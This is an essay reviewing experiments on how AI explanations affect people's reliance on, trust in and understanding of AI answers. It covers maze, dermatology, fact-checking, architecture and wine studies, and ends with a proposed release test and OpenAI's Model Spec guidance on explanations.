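A gentler kind of forcing gives people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

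Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The case for partial explanations assumes that full ones make people careless, which would predict the opposite order. The result better fits the account based on the effort of checking, because a full explanation leaves the reader less to work out. It also counts against a cue account, in which any explanation raises reliance on right and wrong answers alike. However, most adults can follow a path or spot a misspelling, so these studies don't show how partial explanations would affect people who can't evaluate the missing part.

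People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations here too. Checking may feel like less effort to them because they enjoy it. In the maze experiments, however, an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes showed that highlights made less difference to overreliance among people with a high need for cognition, perhaps because they were willing to trace the maze without help.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

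Making people decide first, one of the three forcing designs, is easy to add to almost any system. In the dermatology experiments, people who judged a photograph before seeing the AI's output seemed to defer to the AI less than those who saw its output from the start, but a more recent experiment found the opposite.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read the records of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. About half of the participants saw its prediction at once, and the rest decided first and could change their answer after seeing it. Within each group, about half also saw an explanation listing the three facts that best supported the prediction.

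Deciding first increased the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by nearly 60% (p = .001), with or without an explanation. Explanations had no reliable effect on overreliance. People who decided first also took longer over the study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8, so spending more time did not protect them from overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's prediction.

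It is hard to know how general this is, because everyone saw the same four wrong predictions and received a flat fee with no bonus for accuracy. One possible explanation, based on the cost account, is that people who had already examined a record didn't think it worth examining again when the AI disagreed, and accepting its answer settled the matter. But keeping their own answer would have taken just as little effort, and the cost account alone doesn't predict which they would choose.

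Among people who decided before seeing the prediction, average stated trust was higher with explanations (3.34 out of 5) than without (3.20). Among those who saw the prediction at once, it was lower with explanations (3.09) than without (3.25). If explanations raised trust merely by being present, they should have raised it in both cases. Perhaps people who had already formed an opinion could recognise their own reasons in the explanation, which would mean that its content matters.

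### Whether people open the evidence

Checking sometimes means looking at the evidence behind an answer. Adding source links reduced overreliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though most people never opened one. According to *Show me the evidence*, by Greta Warren and colleagues, people in earlier studies opened links to outside sources 10 to 28% of the time, and about 7% in one study on health questions.

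In their own fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Each of 208 people assessed eight claims and could click to open two short documents per claim. This time 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Making checking easier seems to have led to far more of it, as expected if effort deters people from checking.

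The documents' position on the screen was one of several differences from earlier studies. Participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which prompted them to consider checking. They also had up to five minutes per claim. An experiment that randomly gave some people links and others documents on the page would show how much of the difference in results is due to convenience.

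The researchers did randomly assign the explanations. One group got reasons for the verdict, and another got reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as conflicts between the documents. The third group got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the AI's certainty, effectively a placebic explanation.

| | Repeated verdict | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opened all the evidence** | 83% | 57% | 55% |
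| **Used the AI's verdict when it was right** | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| **Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong** | 36% | 39% | 32% |

People who got real reasons were much less likely to open all the evidence, but there was no reliable difference in how often they relied on wrong verdicts. Under the cue account, the reasons would have reassured people and led them to miss more mistakes. Under the cost account, people opened fewer documents because the reasons already quoted or summarised the relevant parts. The reliance figures fit the cost account somewhat better, although the study could have missed a modest rise in overreliance. Most people evidently still wanted to check after reading the placebic sentence. Without a group that saw no such sentence, we can't tell whether it satisfied anyone's wish to check.

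People who opened the documents still used cues. The researchers had removed the publishers' names, so participants guessed how reliable a document was from its format, its language and, most often, whether it contained statistics.

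## Feeling of understanding and tested understanding

The placebo claim is that explanations raise reliance without improving understanding. Most of the experiments so far measured reliance or trust. Testing whether explanations improve understanding requires a comprehension test, because people judge their own understanding poorly. An explanation could make someone feel that they understand melanoma, or the AI, without making them any better at a task that depends on that understanding.

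### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they can explain how something works in more depth than they really can. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of someone who is surprised to find it hard to explain how a toilet works. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with a method that Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe as follows:

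1. People learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They write step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, which suggests that the drop wasn't only the modesty that any hard test might produce.

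One possible reason is that people confuse two kinds of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce the result. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* makes a similar point about learners who follow what happens in a video and assume they also know why. AI explanations can lead to the same mistake, since someone who can name the feature behind an AI's decision may think they could judge the next case.

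Chromik and colleagues applied the method to AI explanations in 2021. Participants rated their own understanding lower after a test, so they had initially felt they understood more than they could show. Researchers can't tell from this drop alone whether the explanations caused the overconfidence. They need to compare people who saw explanations with people who saw the same AI without them.

It is also unclear whether the illusion is stronger in people with limited capacity. Gaviria and Corredor had 255 students rate their understanding of events in their country's history, with some students under time pressure and a heavier memory load. The added load did not directly change the size of the illusion. In an exploratory analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks had a larger illusion, and those who scored higher on analytical thinking had a smaller one. Knowing a subject may not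 help much. Earlier research that Gaviria and Corredor cite found that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works.

### Four tests of comprehension

The table below gives an example of each main comprehension test. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, used the first two tests with an AI that sorted wines into two types. They explained the AI to some participants with a decision tree, a branching set of rules. On one path, a wine was Type 2 if its alcohol value was above 11, its vinegar taint below 0.56 and its sulphates above 0.5. The wine questions in the table are illustrations based on that path.

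| Test | Example | How someone could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Predict the output** | A wine has alcohol 13, vinegar taint 0.4 and sulphates 0.77. Which type will the AI choose? | Read the answer off the explanation |
| **Predict the response to a change** | Change one value as little as possible so that the AI chooses the other type. (Lower the sulphates to just under 0.5.) | Repeat a change that worked last time |
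| **Spot errors** | The AI judges the fat in a plate of churros by comparing it to sweet potato fries. Is its answer right? | Distrust every answer |
| **Solve new cases alone** | Is this building Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian? | Know the subject already |

Researchers can avoid the shortcuts in the last column by hiding the explanation during the test, including right answers among the wrong ones, and testing people before they see the AI.

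### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Prediction tests are popular because they are easy to run and score. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether results from these tests carry over to real decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people 24 pictures of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgment of whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either pictures of four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

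In one experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and made their own decision about the fat content. Everyone in these groups saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferred by, when predicting the AI** | 62% | 38% |
| **Correct predictions** | 64% | 64% |
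| **Preferred by, when deciding** | 37% | 63% |
| **Correct decisions when the AI was right** | 78% | 81% |
| **Correct decisions when the AI was wrong** | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test suggested that ingredient lists and similar meals were equally useful as explanations, and that people would prefer the similar meals. When people made real decisions, most preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the lists than with similar meals (p = .01). The question had only two possible answers, so the results imply that people followed 52% of the AI's wrong answers with ingredient lists and 37% with similar meals.

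People's sense of understanding was also a poor guide. After each decision, participants rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation". The average rating was 3.84 out of 5 with explanations and 3.67 without, and it did not differ reliably between the two explanation formats. The mere presence of an explanation may therefore make people feel they understand more. But the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of .009 suggests, because the test appears to treat 2,016 ratings from 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people saw the AI without explanations.

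Buçinca and colleagues argue that the results diverged because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can ignore the explanation when making a decision. People who predicted the AI's answer found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar meals. The researchers suspect that people making decisions avoided this effort by accepting the AI's answer, as the cost account would predict. They also suggest that a demanding explanation may have made the AI seem more competent, which would be a cue effect.

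A small follow-up fits the idea that attention made the difference. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction test. Talking about the explanations may have forced them to pay attention. But most of the 11 were graduate students, who may have differed from the online participants in other ways.

The two main experiments differed in more than the task, since only the people predicting the AI's answers knew the true fat content. Still, the change in preference was large, and the researchers found the same main results when they repeated both experiments. A prediction test can show what people can do with an explanation when they have to use it, but people making real decisions may not use it at all.

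### What people learn from wrong explanations

If an explanation works purely as a placebo, people should learn nothing from it, whether it is right or wrong. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first read a description of the three styles, then classified six buildings alone, twelve in the main task and six more alone.

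During the main task, three of the four groups had help from GPT-4o, which always named the right style. One of these groups saw only the style's name, another also saw a correct explanation, and the third saw the name with an explanation describing features of a different style. At the end, participants described each style in writing, and a language model scored their descriptions for accuracy.

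| | No AI | Style only | Wrong explanation | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct in the main task** | 60.8% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| **Correct alone afterwards** | 51.3% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| **Change from the first test (points)** | −2.9 | +13.8 | +11.2 | +13.7 |
| **Score for written descriptions** | 57.2% | 62.4% | 54.6% | 60.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues' results do not establish their abstract's conclusion that wrong explanations damaged people's later ability to do the task alone. People who had seen wrong explanations scored about nine points lower afterwards than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .085). Most of this gap also existed before the AI gave any help, since the published gains imply that the group with correct explanations started almost seven points ahead. The two groups improved by similar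 amounts (p = .97).

The written descriptions are better evidence that wrong explanations did harm. People who had seen wrong explanations scored about eight points lower than people who had seen only the style (p = .046), so some of them had probably absorbed the false content, even though they could have opened a correct description of the styles at any time during the main task. But the evidence is thin, because their scores were not reliably lower than those of people who had seen correct explanations or no AI.

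People's reliance on the AI also depended on what the explanation said, not only on whether there was one. The AI was always right, so people's accuracy in the main task measures how often they followed it. They followed it less often when the explanations were wrong than when they were correct (p = .021).

Other results support the claim that explanations do not improve understanding. People improved by about 14 points whether they saw only the style or also a correct explanation, and correct explanations did not improve their written descriptions either. Seeing the right answer may have taught them as much as seeing the reasons for it. However, each group had only 40 people and each test only six buildings, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

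### Content that people absorb without evaluating

Besides acting as a placebo or producing comprehension, an explanation can have a third outcome, in which people absorb its content without evaluating it. This happens when someone learns a false rule from an explanation. The explanation was not a placebo, because its content changed what they believe, but they have not gained comprehension, because the rule is false. An unaided test can distinguish the three outcomes if it includes people who saw correct explanations, people who saw wrong ones and people who saw none.

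| Performance compared with no explanation | After a correct explanation | After a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Placebo** | No change | No change |
| **Absorbed without evaluation** | Better | Worse |
| **Evaluated and understood** | Better | No change |

An experiment that uses only correct explanations can't distinguish the last two rows. In the Social Security experiment, informative messages improved people's later answers, but every message was correct, so people who believed them all would have done as well as people who evaluated them. The building experiment included wrong explanations, but its results don't fully match any row. People's written descriptions were worse after wrong explanations than after seeing the style alone, as in the middle row, but correct explanations did not make them better.

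Absorbing content without evaluating it is often sensible. Students accept most of what a textbook says, and they learn from it because textbooks are usually right. But a false explanation can do harm even after someone stops using the AI. A person who reads in a mistaken explanation that melanomas always itch may later ignore a suspicious mole because it doesn't itch. An empty explanation could make them accept one wrong diagnosis, but it would not give them a false rule to apply to other moles.

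People with limited background seem especially likely to believe a false rule because they don't know enough to reject it. The building experiment included no experts, so it can't show whether they would have rejected the rule.

### Explanations that people have to use

People may learn little from an explanation that comes with the answer. In 2022, Gajos and Mamykina studied this in three experiments on nutrition. People made better choices when they got an AI's recommendation and an explanation, but they did not learn from them. They also did not learn when they made their own choice before seeing them. They learned when they got only an explanation and had to work out the answer themselves.

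This may be why people learned no more about buildings from correct explanations than from the names of the styles. They were already given the style, so they could finish the task without using the explanation.

Explanations can also teach people about the AI itself. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict an AI's judgments about wine, people's incomes or types of forest. Some participants saw bars showing how much each input had contributed to the AI's judgment. In each practice case, they made one prediction without the bars and another with them, then saw the AI's answer. When the researchers later hid the bars, these participants predicted the AI's judgments better than people who had never seen any bars, although the strength of the result varied between the three topics.

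That is fairly good evidence of comprehension, because people had to apply what they had learned to new cases. Their scores with the bars visible are weaker evidence. Some bars showed which answer each input supported, so people could predict the AI by roughly adding them up, without knowing why any input mattered.

The bars affected some readers who misunderstood them. In a preliminary study in which 20 students thought aloud, one decided that the AI chose Type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, regardless of how much of either the wine contained. Others found the bars confusing and went back to looking for patterns in the wines.

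*Rules or Weights?* compared two explanation formats with 340 people, who predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. One format was a decision tree, which gave a sequence of rules, and the other was weights, which are numbers showing how strongly each input counted for or against an answer. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

People correctly predicted the AI's answer for 74.8% of wines and 78.7% of mushrooms when they could see the tree, but for only 63.9% of each when it was hidden. People who had learned the weights did about as well when the weights were hidden as when they were visible, and correctly predicted the AI's answer for 72.3% of wines from memory. But for mushrooms, people did better with a visible tree than with visible weights (78.7% against 65.6%).

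The format that was easier to use on the screen was not always easier to remember. In interviews, some students forgot the decision tree's thresholds or mixed them up. Students using weights could often manage by remembering roughly which inputs mattered and in which direction. A designer who tested people only with the explanation visible would miss this difference.

Changing the AI's answer was harder than predicting it. People managed to change it for 43.6% of wines after learning the weights and 26.8% after learning the tree. Some of the interviewed students repeated a change they had made before. Someone might therefore predict an AI's decisions fairly well without knowing what they would need to change to get a different one, which matters to a person who has been refused a loan.

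This experiment can't show how much either format helped overall, because everyone got an explanation. People also saw the AI's answer after each prediction and may have learned much of what they knew from that feedback. The comparison between the tree and the weights is stronger evidence, since both groups got the feedback.

Both studies also excluded many of the people most relevant to the placebo claim. *CoAX* turned away 165 people, a third of the total, who failed comprehension questions before the experiment. *Rules or Weights?* excluded 300, nearly half. Some probably hadn't paid attention, but others may have been unable to understand the explanations. The results show that people who can understand an explanation can learn from it, but not how much it would help everyone else.

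### Algorithms that people can predict without explanations

People can sometimes learn to predict an AI without any explanation. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

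Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions:

- *Available*: the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind. The number of likes does, but the number of commas doesn't.
- *Compact*: people can treat it as one idea rather than an odd combination of several.
- *Aligned*: the algorithm applies the idea in much the same way as the person would.

People's predictions were correct 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other 20, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest average among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the 20 was 61.6%. Technical complexity did not explain the difference, since people could predict a language model's ratings of writing quality but not the result of a simple calculation based on commas.

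The test was easier than predicting a real feed because all the posts were about politics and each comparison involved posts that the algorithm had ranked far apart. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met the conditions. But the gap between the two groups was large, and the results don't suggest that lay people are generally unable to understand AI.

Participants also described how they thought the algorithm worked. For algorithms that met all three conditions, 61% gave a largely or completely correct description, compared with less than 1% for the other algorithms. Some participants predicted well for the wrong reason. One got 87% right by ranking shorter posts higher, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Her rule worked because post length was correlated with those counts in this set of posts, and it could fail on a different set.

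Many participants with wrong theories said they were unsure of them. Nobody had given them an explanation, so they had less reason to think they understood the algorithm. A fluent but uninformative explanation might have removed that useful doubt, though the experiment did not test this. Some participants were also too confident in their vague theories, so people can have an illusion of understanding even without an AI explanation.

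The three conditions depend on what a person already knows. Popowski and colleagues note that most people would struggle to predict the output of an algorithm that distinguishes American crows from common ravens, because they don't know the difference themselves. A dermatologist might predict a skin classifier's output by judging the same mole themselves, but a lay person lacks the expertise to do this. Even the dermatologist might fail to predict the classifier's mistakes, because that is where its output differs from an expert's judgment.

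## Designing explanations for people with limited background

A few sentences on a phone will not teach a lay person to judge moles, so designers must choose another goal for them. The sentences might help the reader notice when the AI is wrong, teach them something for next time, or give them grounds to object to a decision. The experiments support several designs, but each has a drawback.

| Design | For | Against |
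|---|---|---|
| **The answer alone** | There are no fluent reasons to make a wrong answer more convincing. | People follow many wrong answers even without reasons, and they have nothing to check or dispute. |
| **Sources or evidence** | Readers who look at them can catch mistakes. | Most people don't open links, and lay readers may not understand what they find. |
| **Arguments for and against** | People accepted fewer wrong answers than after a one-sided argument. | They accepted fewer right answers too. |
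| **A decision before the AI's answer** | People form their own view first. | In one experiment, this increased overreliance. |
| **Reasons without an answer** | People learned about nutrition this way. | Someone with a worrying mole wants an answer and may work out the wrong one. |

The right design depends mainly on whether readers could catch a mistake if they tried. When they could, as with a route through a maze, the explanation should make checking as quick as possible. Better reasons will not help much when readers couldn't catch the mistake, as with the mole, so the designer has to limit the harm a wrong answer can do.

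### Three explanations of one verdict

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the classifier misclassified a dysplastic nevus, a harmless kind of mole that often looks irregular, as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. The invented texts below explain the same wrong classification in three ways.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| **Placebic reason** | "The result is melanoma because your photograph fits the pattern of melanoma." |
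| **Persuasive paragraph** | "Your mole shows several classic warning signs of melanoma. Its two halves clearly differ in shape, its border is irregular, and its colour ranges from light to dark brown. Taken together, these features point strongly to melanoma." |
| **Checkable text (a proposal to be tested)** | "The AI's result is melanoma. One sign that fits this result is that the two halves of the mole look different. Imagine a line through the middle and compare them. Some harmless moles are uneven too, so this sign does not settle the question. Ask a doctor to examine the mole this week, even if the halves look the same to you." |

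The placebic reason gives the reader nothing to check. The persuasive paragraph might describe the mole accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis.

The checkable text has a similar weakness. A reader who compares the two halves of this mole will probably find that they differ, and may then believe the wrong verdict more firmly. Checking whether a sign is present catches explanations that describe the mole wrongly, but GPT-4V rarely described signs that weren't there, so this check is easy but reveals few of the AI's mistakes.

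The proposal therefore depends more on its last two sentences. Readers learn from the sentence about harmless moles that the verdict can be wrong even when the sign is real. The advice to see a doctor makes their next step depend less on whether the verdict is right.

That advice matters even more when the verdict is "harmless", because a mistake could delay cancer treatment. A checkable text for that verdict might mention that the mole is all one colour, add that some melanomas are too, and advise the reader to see a doctor if the mole is new, changing or bleeding. Doctors would have to choose the warning signs and the time limits.

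The proposal could also make people too cautious. The stated doubt might lead them to dismiss correct verdicts, and the AI would not save anyone a visit to the doctor if it told everyone to go. If the text did better than the persuasive paragraph, the cause could be the check, the doubt, the advice or the calmer tone. An experiment should therefore include versions that each leave out one sentence, and should ask people both what they think the mole is and what they would do about it.

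A designer might also want to state how often the AI is wrong, which was one photograph in six in that experiment. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Papenkordt and colleagues in which numbers such as certainty scores could help people identify errors, but combining numbers with verbal explanations increased blind trust in the AI. An error rate is a different kind of number, but this result is a reason to test it separately before adding it to the text.

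### Knowing the name and knowing what to do

*Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a Google experiment on how well lay people use a dermatology AI. The 2,345 participants saw descriptions and photographs of skin problems and imagined the problems were their own. One group looked for information with their usual tools, such as web searches. Another used a prototype AI that displayed three to seven possible conditions, with textbook pictures and details of symptoms and treatments. A third used the same screen, but a panel of dermatologists supplied the conditions, to imitate an AI that was always right.

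| | Usual tools | AI | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named the right condition** | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| **Chose the right next step** | 60% | No reliable improvement | 63.5% |

The AI nearly tripled the share of people who named the right condition, partly because more people were willing to name one (62%, compared with 41% using their usual tools). Among those who named a condition, the share who were right rose from about 20% to 37%. But the share of all participants who named a wrong condition also rose, from about 33% to 39%. People using the AI were also more confident in their guesses.

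Getting better at naming the condition barely helped people decide what to do. Even the dermatologists' list raised the share of right next steps by only 3.5 percentage points, so a more accurate AI would probably not solve the problem. People using the AI were also slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30%, against 27% for those using their usual tools).

Sayres and Liu suggest that the information may have been too general. It described each condition but not how severe the case was, and Google had deliberately avoided telling people what to do. This somewhat supports including advice about seeing a doctor, although no group received any. The experiment also can't show what the pictures and details contributed, because nobody saw the AI's list of conditions without them.

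In an earlier Google study, 110 people used a similar app for their own skin problems and then spoke to a clinician. The clinicians, who could use the app during the conversation, found its suggestions consistent with their own assessment 86% of the time and called it helpful 92% of the time. Helping people talk to an expert may be one of the best uses of an explanation they can't evaluate themselves.

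### Plain language

Plain wording seems like an obvious improvement because it makes explanations easier to check. Nobody can check an explanation they can't read, but a person who doesn't know the word "asymmetry" can still compare the two halves of a mole.

Plainer wording can also make checking seem less necessary. Suppose it halves the effort of checking but raises a person's estimate of how often the AI is right from 80% to 90%. By the earlier inequality, the expected gain from checking also halves, so the person has no more reason to check than before. In the mole example, a check reveals so few mistakes that making it easier achieves almost nothing, but the person still becomes more confident in the AI.

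An explanation that is easy to understand can mislead people even if everything in it is true. Meske and colleagues cite work by Xuan and colleagues (2025), who found that visual formats were easy to understand but led people to draw conclusions the explanations did not support.

Simplifying also means leaving things out, and CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a European think tank on regulation, notes that some of what is left out may matter to some users. To distinguish acceptable simplification from misrepresentation, Meske and colleagues suggest that designers may omit detail as long as what remains is true of the system's basis for its answer, but may never add reasons that this basis does not support.

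GPT-4V could not reliably meet that standard, because it played no part in producing the classifier's result and could not determine whether the mole's shape had influenced it. The proposed text therefore presents the uneven halves as a sign that "fits" the result, not as its cause.

Designers should still write plainly, because many readers can't use complicated text at all. But most of the text should cover what the reader can check or do. For example, a clear explanation of how borders distinguish melanomas from harmless moles may be less useful than a clear warning that the reader can't tell whether a mole is melanoma by looking at its border.

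### Adapting explanations to the reader

A language model can write a different explanation for every reader. Meske and colleagues interviewed six nursing staff who provide home care in Germany, and six AI experts, to work out what such explanations would need. From these interviews and earlier research, they derived five requirements:

- Explanations should help people make sense of a recommendation in their own work.
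- They should use natural language and let people ask questions.
- They should favour what makes sense in context over complete technical detail, while remaining true.
- They should adapt to a person's expertise, language, culture and disabilities.
- They should avoid giving people more information than they can take in.

The interviews support some of this. Nursing trainees from India still faced language barriers after German lessons, so a translation could make an otherwise unusable explanation usable. Staff tolerated more detail on quiet evening shifts but wanted only "the bottom line" when they were busy.

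Some staff also wanted explanations that "sound like advice from a colleague". This is a riskier wish to follow, because a friendly, human tone can persuade people regardless of the content. Twelve interviews can show what people want from explanations, but not which explanations help them notice mistakes. In the experiment on meals, people who made decisions with the AI's help caught fewer of its mistakes with the format they preferred.

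Several other studies measure preferences or impressions. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared six styles of explanation and found that their value to people depended on the context and the person. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), people rated how well explanations of film recommendations supported their understanding. The average was 4.94 without an explanation, 4.97 with a generic one and 5.38 with one tailored to the context. Tailored explanations made people feel that they understood more, but generic ones did not. The study did not test whether people actually understood more.

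Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested how tailoring explanations to people's criteria affects their decisions. They gave 167 people three decision-making tasks, inferred which criteria each person used, and then varied how closely the AI's explanations matched those criteria. If the task were house-hunting, for example, someone who cares most about noise would get a matching explanation that the recommended flat is quiet.

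In two of the tasks, one with objective answers and one that was a matter of taste, people agreed with the AI more often when the match was closer. In a high-stakes task, matching mainly improved people's opinions of the AI and its explanations, but did not improve their decisions. Matching also made people more alike in how easily the explanations influenced them. If that holds elsewhere, people who usually resist persuasive explanations would lose some of their advantage.

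The content of the explanation matters, so this is not strictly a placebo effect. But the content persuades people by matching what they already look for, which has little to do with whether the AI is right. Yang and colleagues warn that inaccurate explanations can steer people if they are plausible. Participants found inaccurate matched explanations much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the task about taste, and generally expected the system to disclose them.

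Tone raises a similar problem. According to *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), researchers had mostly studied how an explanation's wording affects people's perceptions of an AI, not their decisions. Meske and colleagues cite research by Calisto and colleagues in which junior clinicians benefited from more directive advice, while senior ones preferred suggestions. Directive advice could help beginners if the AI is right, but they are also the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

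The system also has to estimate how much the reader knows. One of the AI experts complained that the AI "doesn't really know what my knowledge level is". Asking people may not solve this, because self-ratings reflect confidence as well as knowledge.

Adapting an explanation's language, length and format seems safer than choosing reasons that a particular reader will find convincing. Some adaptation to people's beliefs can still help. For instance, explanations that anticipated people's likely mistakes improved their skill at choosing exercises. Those explanations addressed a belief that might be wrong, whereas explanations matched to a reader appeal to criteria the reader already has. A designer can test whether tailoring only persuades people by tailoring explanations of wrong answers and measuring whether more people accept those answers.

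### A test before release

Satisfaction surveys and average accuracy can both make a persuasive explanation look helpful. Before releasing an explanation, a developer could test it as follows:

1. Recruit people like the intended users, and measure their knowledge of the subject with a short quiz before they see the AI.
2. Randomly give each person the AI's answers with no explanation, with the real explanations or with placebic ones of the same length, tone and format.
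3. Show everyone both right and wrong answers, without telling them which are right. The wrong answers should be mistakes that the system really makes, with the explanations that it really writes for them.
4. Record whether people follow each answer. If the explanation is supposed to teach them something, test them afterwards without the AI.
5. Analyse the low-capacity users separately, because an average over everyone can hide opposite effects in novices and experts.

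A real AI system may make too few mistakes for a test to measure overreliance precisely. The developer can make half of the test answers wrong, as Palod and colleagues did, and later weight the results by the system's actual accuracy. But people who notice many mistakes may become unusually suspicious, so a second, smaller test should use a realistic error rate.

The low-capacity users should meet these criteria, which the developer sets before seeing the results. The five-point limit is only an example.

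| Comparison | Pass if | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Real explanation and none** | People follow wrong answers at most 5 percentage points more often. | The explanation increases overreliance. |
| **Real explanation and none** | The gap between following right and wrong answers widens. | People do not follow the AI more selectively. |
| **Real and placebic explanations** | The gap is wider with the real explanation. | The information makes no useful difference. |
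| **Unaided test, if the aim is to teach** | People score higher after the real explanation than after either alternative. | They do not learn from the content. |

An explanation meets the five-point limit only if the upper end of the margin of error for the measured increase is below five points. If only the measured increase had to be below five, a small, imprecise study would be the easiest way to pass.

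*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an idea of how many people it takes to test an explanation. In this pilot study, 121 people, who were not required to have expertise in lending, assessed loan applications with an AI's help. Average overreliance was 62.0% without explanations, 62.5% when the explanation gave the factors behind the AI's recommendation, and 70.9% when it gave predicted outcomes. With about 40 people per group, the 8.9-point rise from no explanations to predicted outcomes has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

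In that study, individual overreliance rates had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. If that is typical, and an explanation has no effect on overreliance, a developer would need about 310 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point rise. Three groups would need about 930 people, all low-capacity users. Detecting a five-point widening of the gap could take up to twice as many, because the gap is the difference between two uncertain rates. Although large for a university, an experiment of this size would be small for a company whose app gives medical advice to millions.

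Judged by their average effects, the written reasons in the mole experiment would have failed, since they raised agreement more when the AI was wrong (6.5 points) than when it was right (4.8 points). A developer could object that the reasons still improved overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Whether that justifies them depends on the cost of mistakes. Let *h* be the harm from following one more wrong verdict, divided by the benefit of following one more right one. The reasons are worthwhile on balance if

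0.83 · 4.8 > 0.17 · *h* · 6.5,

which means that *h* must be below about 3.7. If someone with a harmless mole believes a verdict of melanoma, the harm may be a few days of worry and an unnecessary appointment. If someone with melanoma believes that it is harmless, the harm could be much more than 3.7 times the benefit of an additional right decision. A release test should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately.

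The developer also has to repeat the test when the model changes. A new model may make different mistakes and write more convincing reasons for them, even if the screen looks the same.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants its models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, and to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

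Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on users' judgement. Under this guidance, a model should consider how users might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". It can point these out, for instance to someone about to send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what a person might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A mole explanation that mentions a reason for doubt fits this guidance better than a one-sided paragraph.

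The Spec also covers personalisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model compares job offers using priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. The model may do this if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that a model should not use what it knows about people to steer its answers without their knowledge. Secretly choosing reasons to match a user's criteria, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, would conflict with both rules.

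OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style so that models can adapt to what people prefer, which could work against these aims. If people prefer smooth, confident explanations, adapting to them could make wrong answers more persuasive. However, OpenAI kept a stronger default of approaching questions objectively, and it doesn't want models to infer a preferred perspective from what people seem to want to hear.

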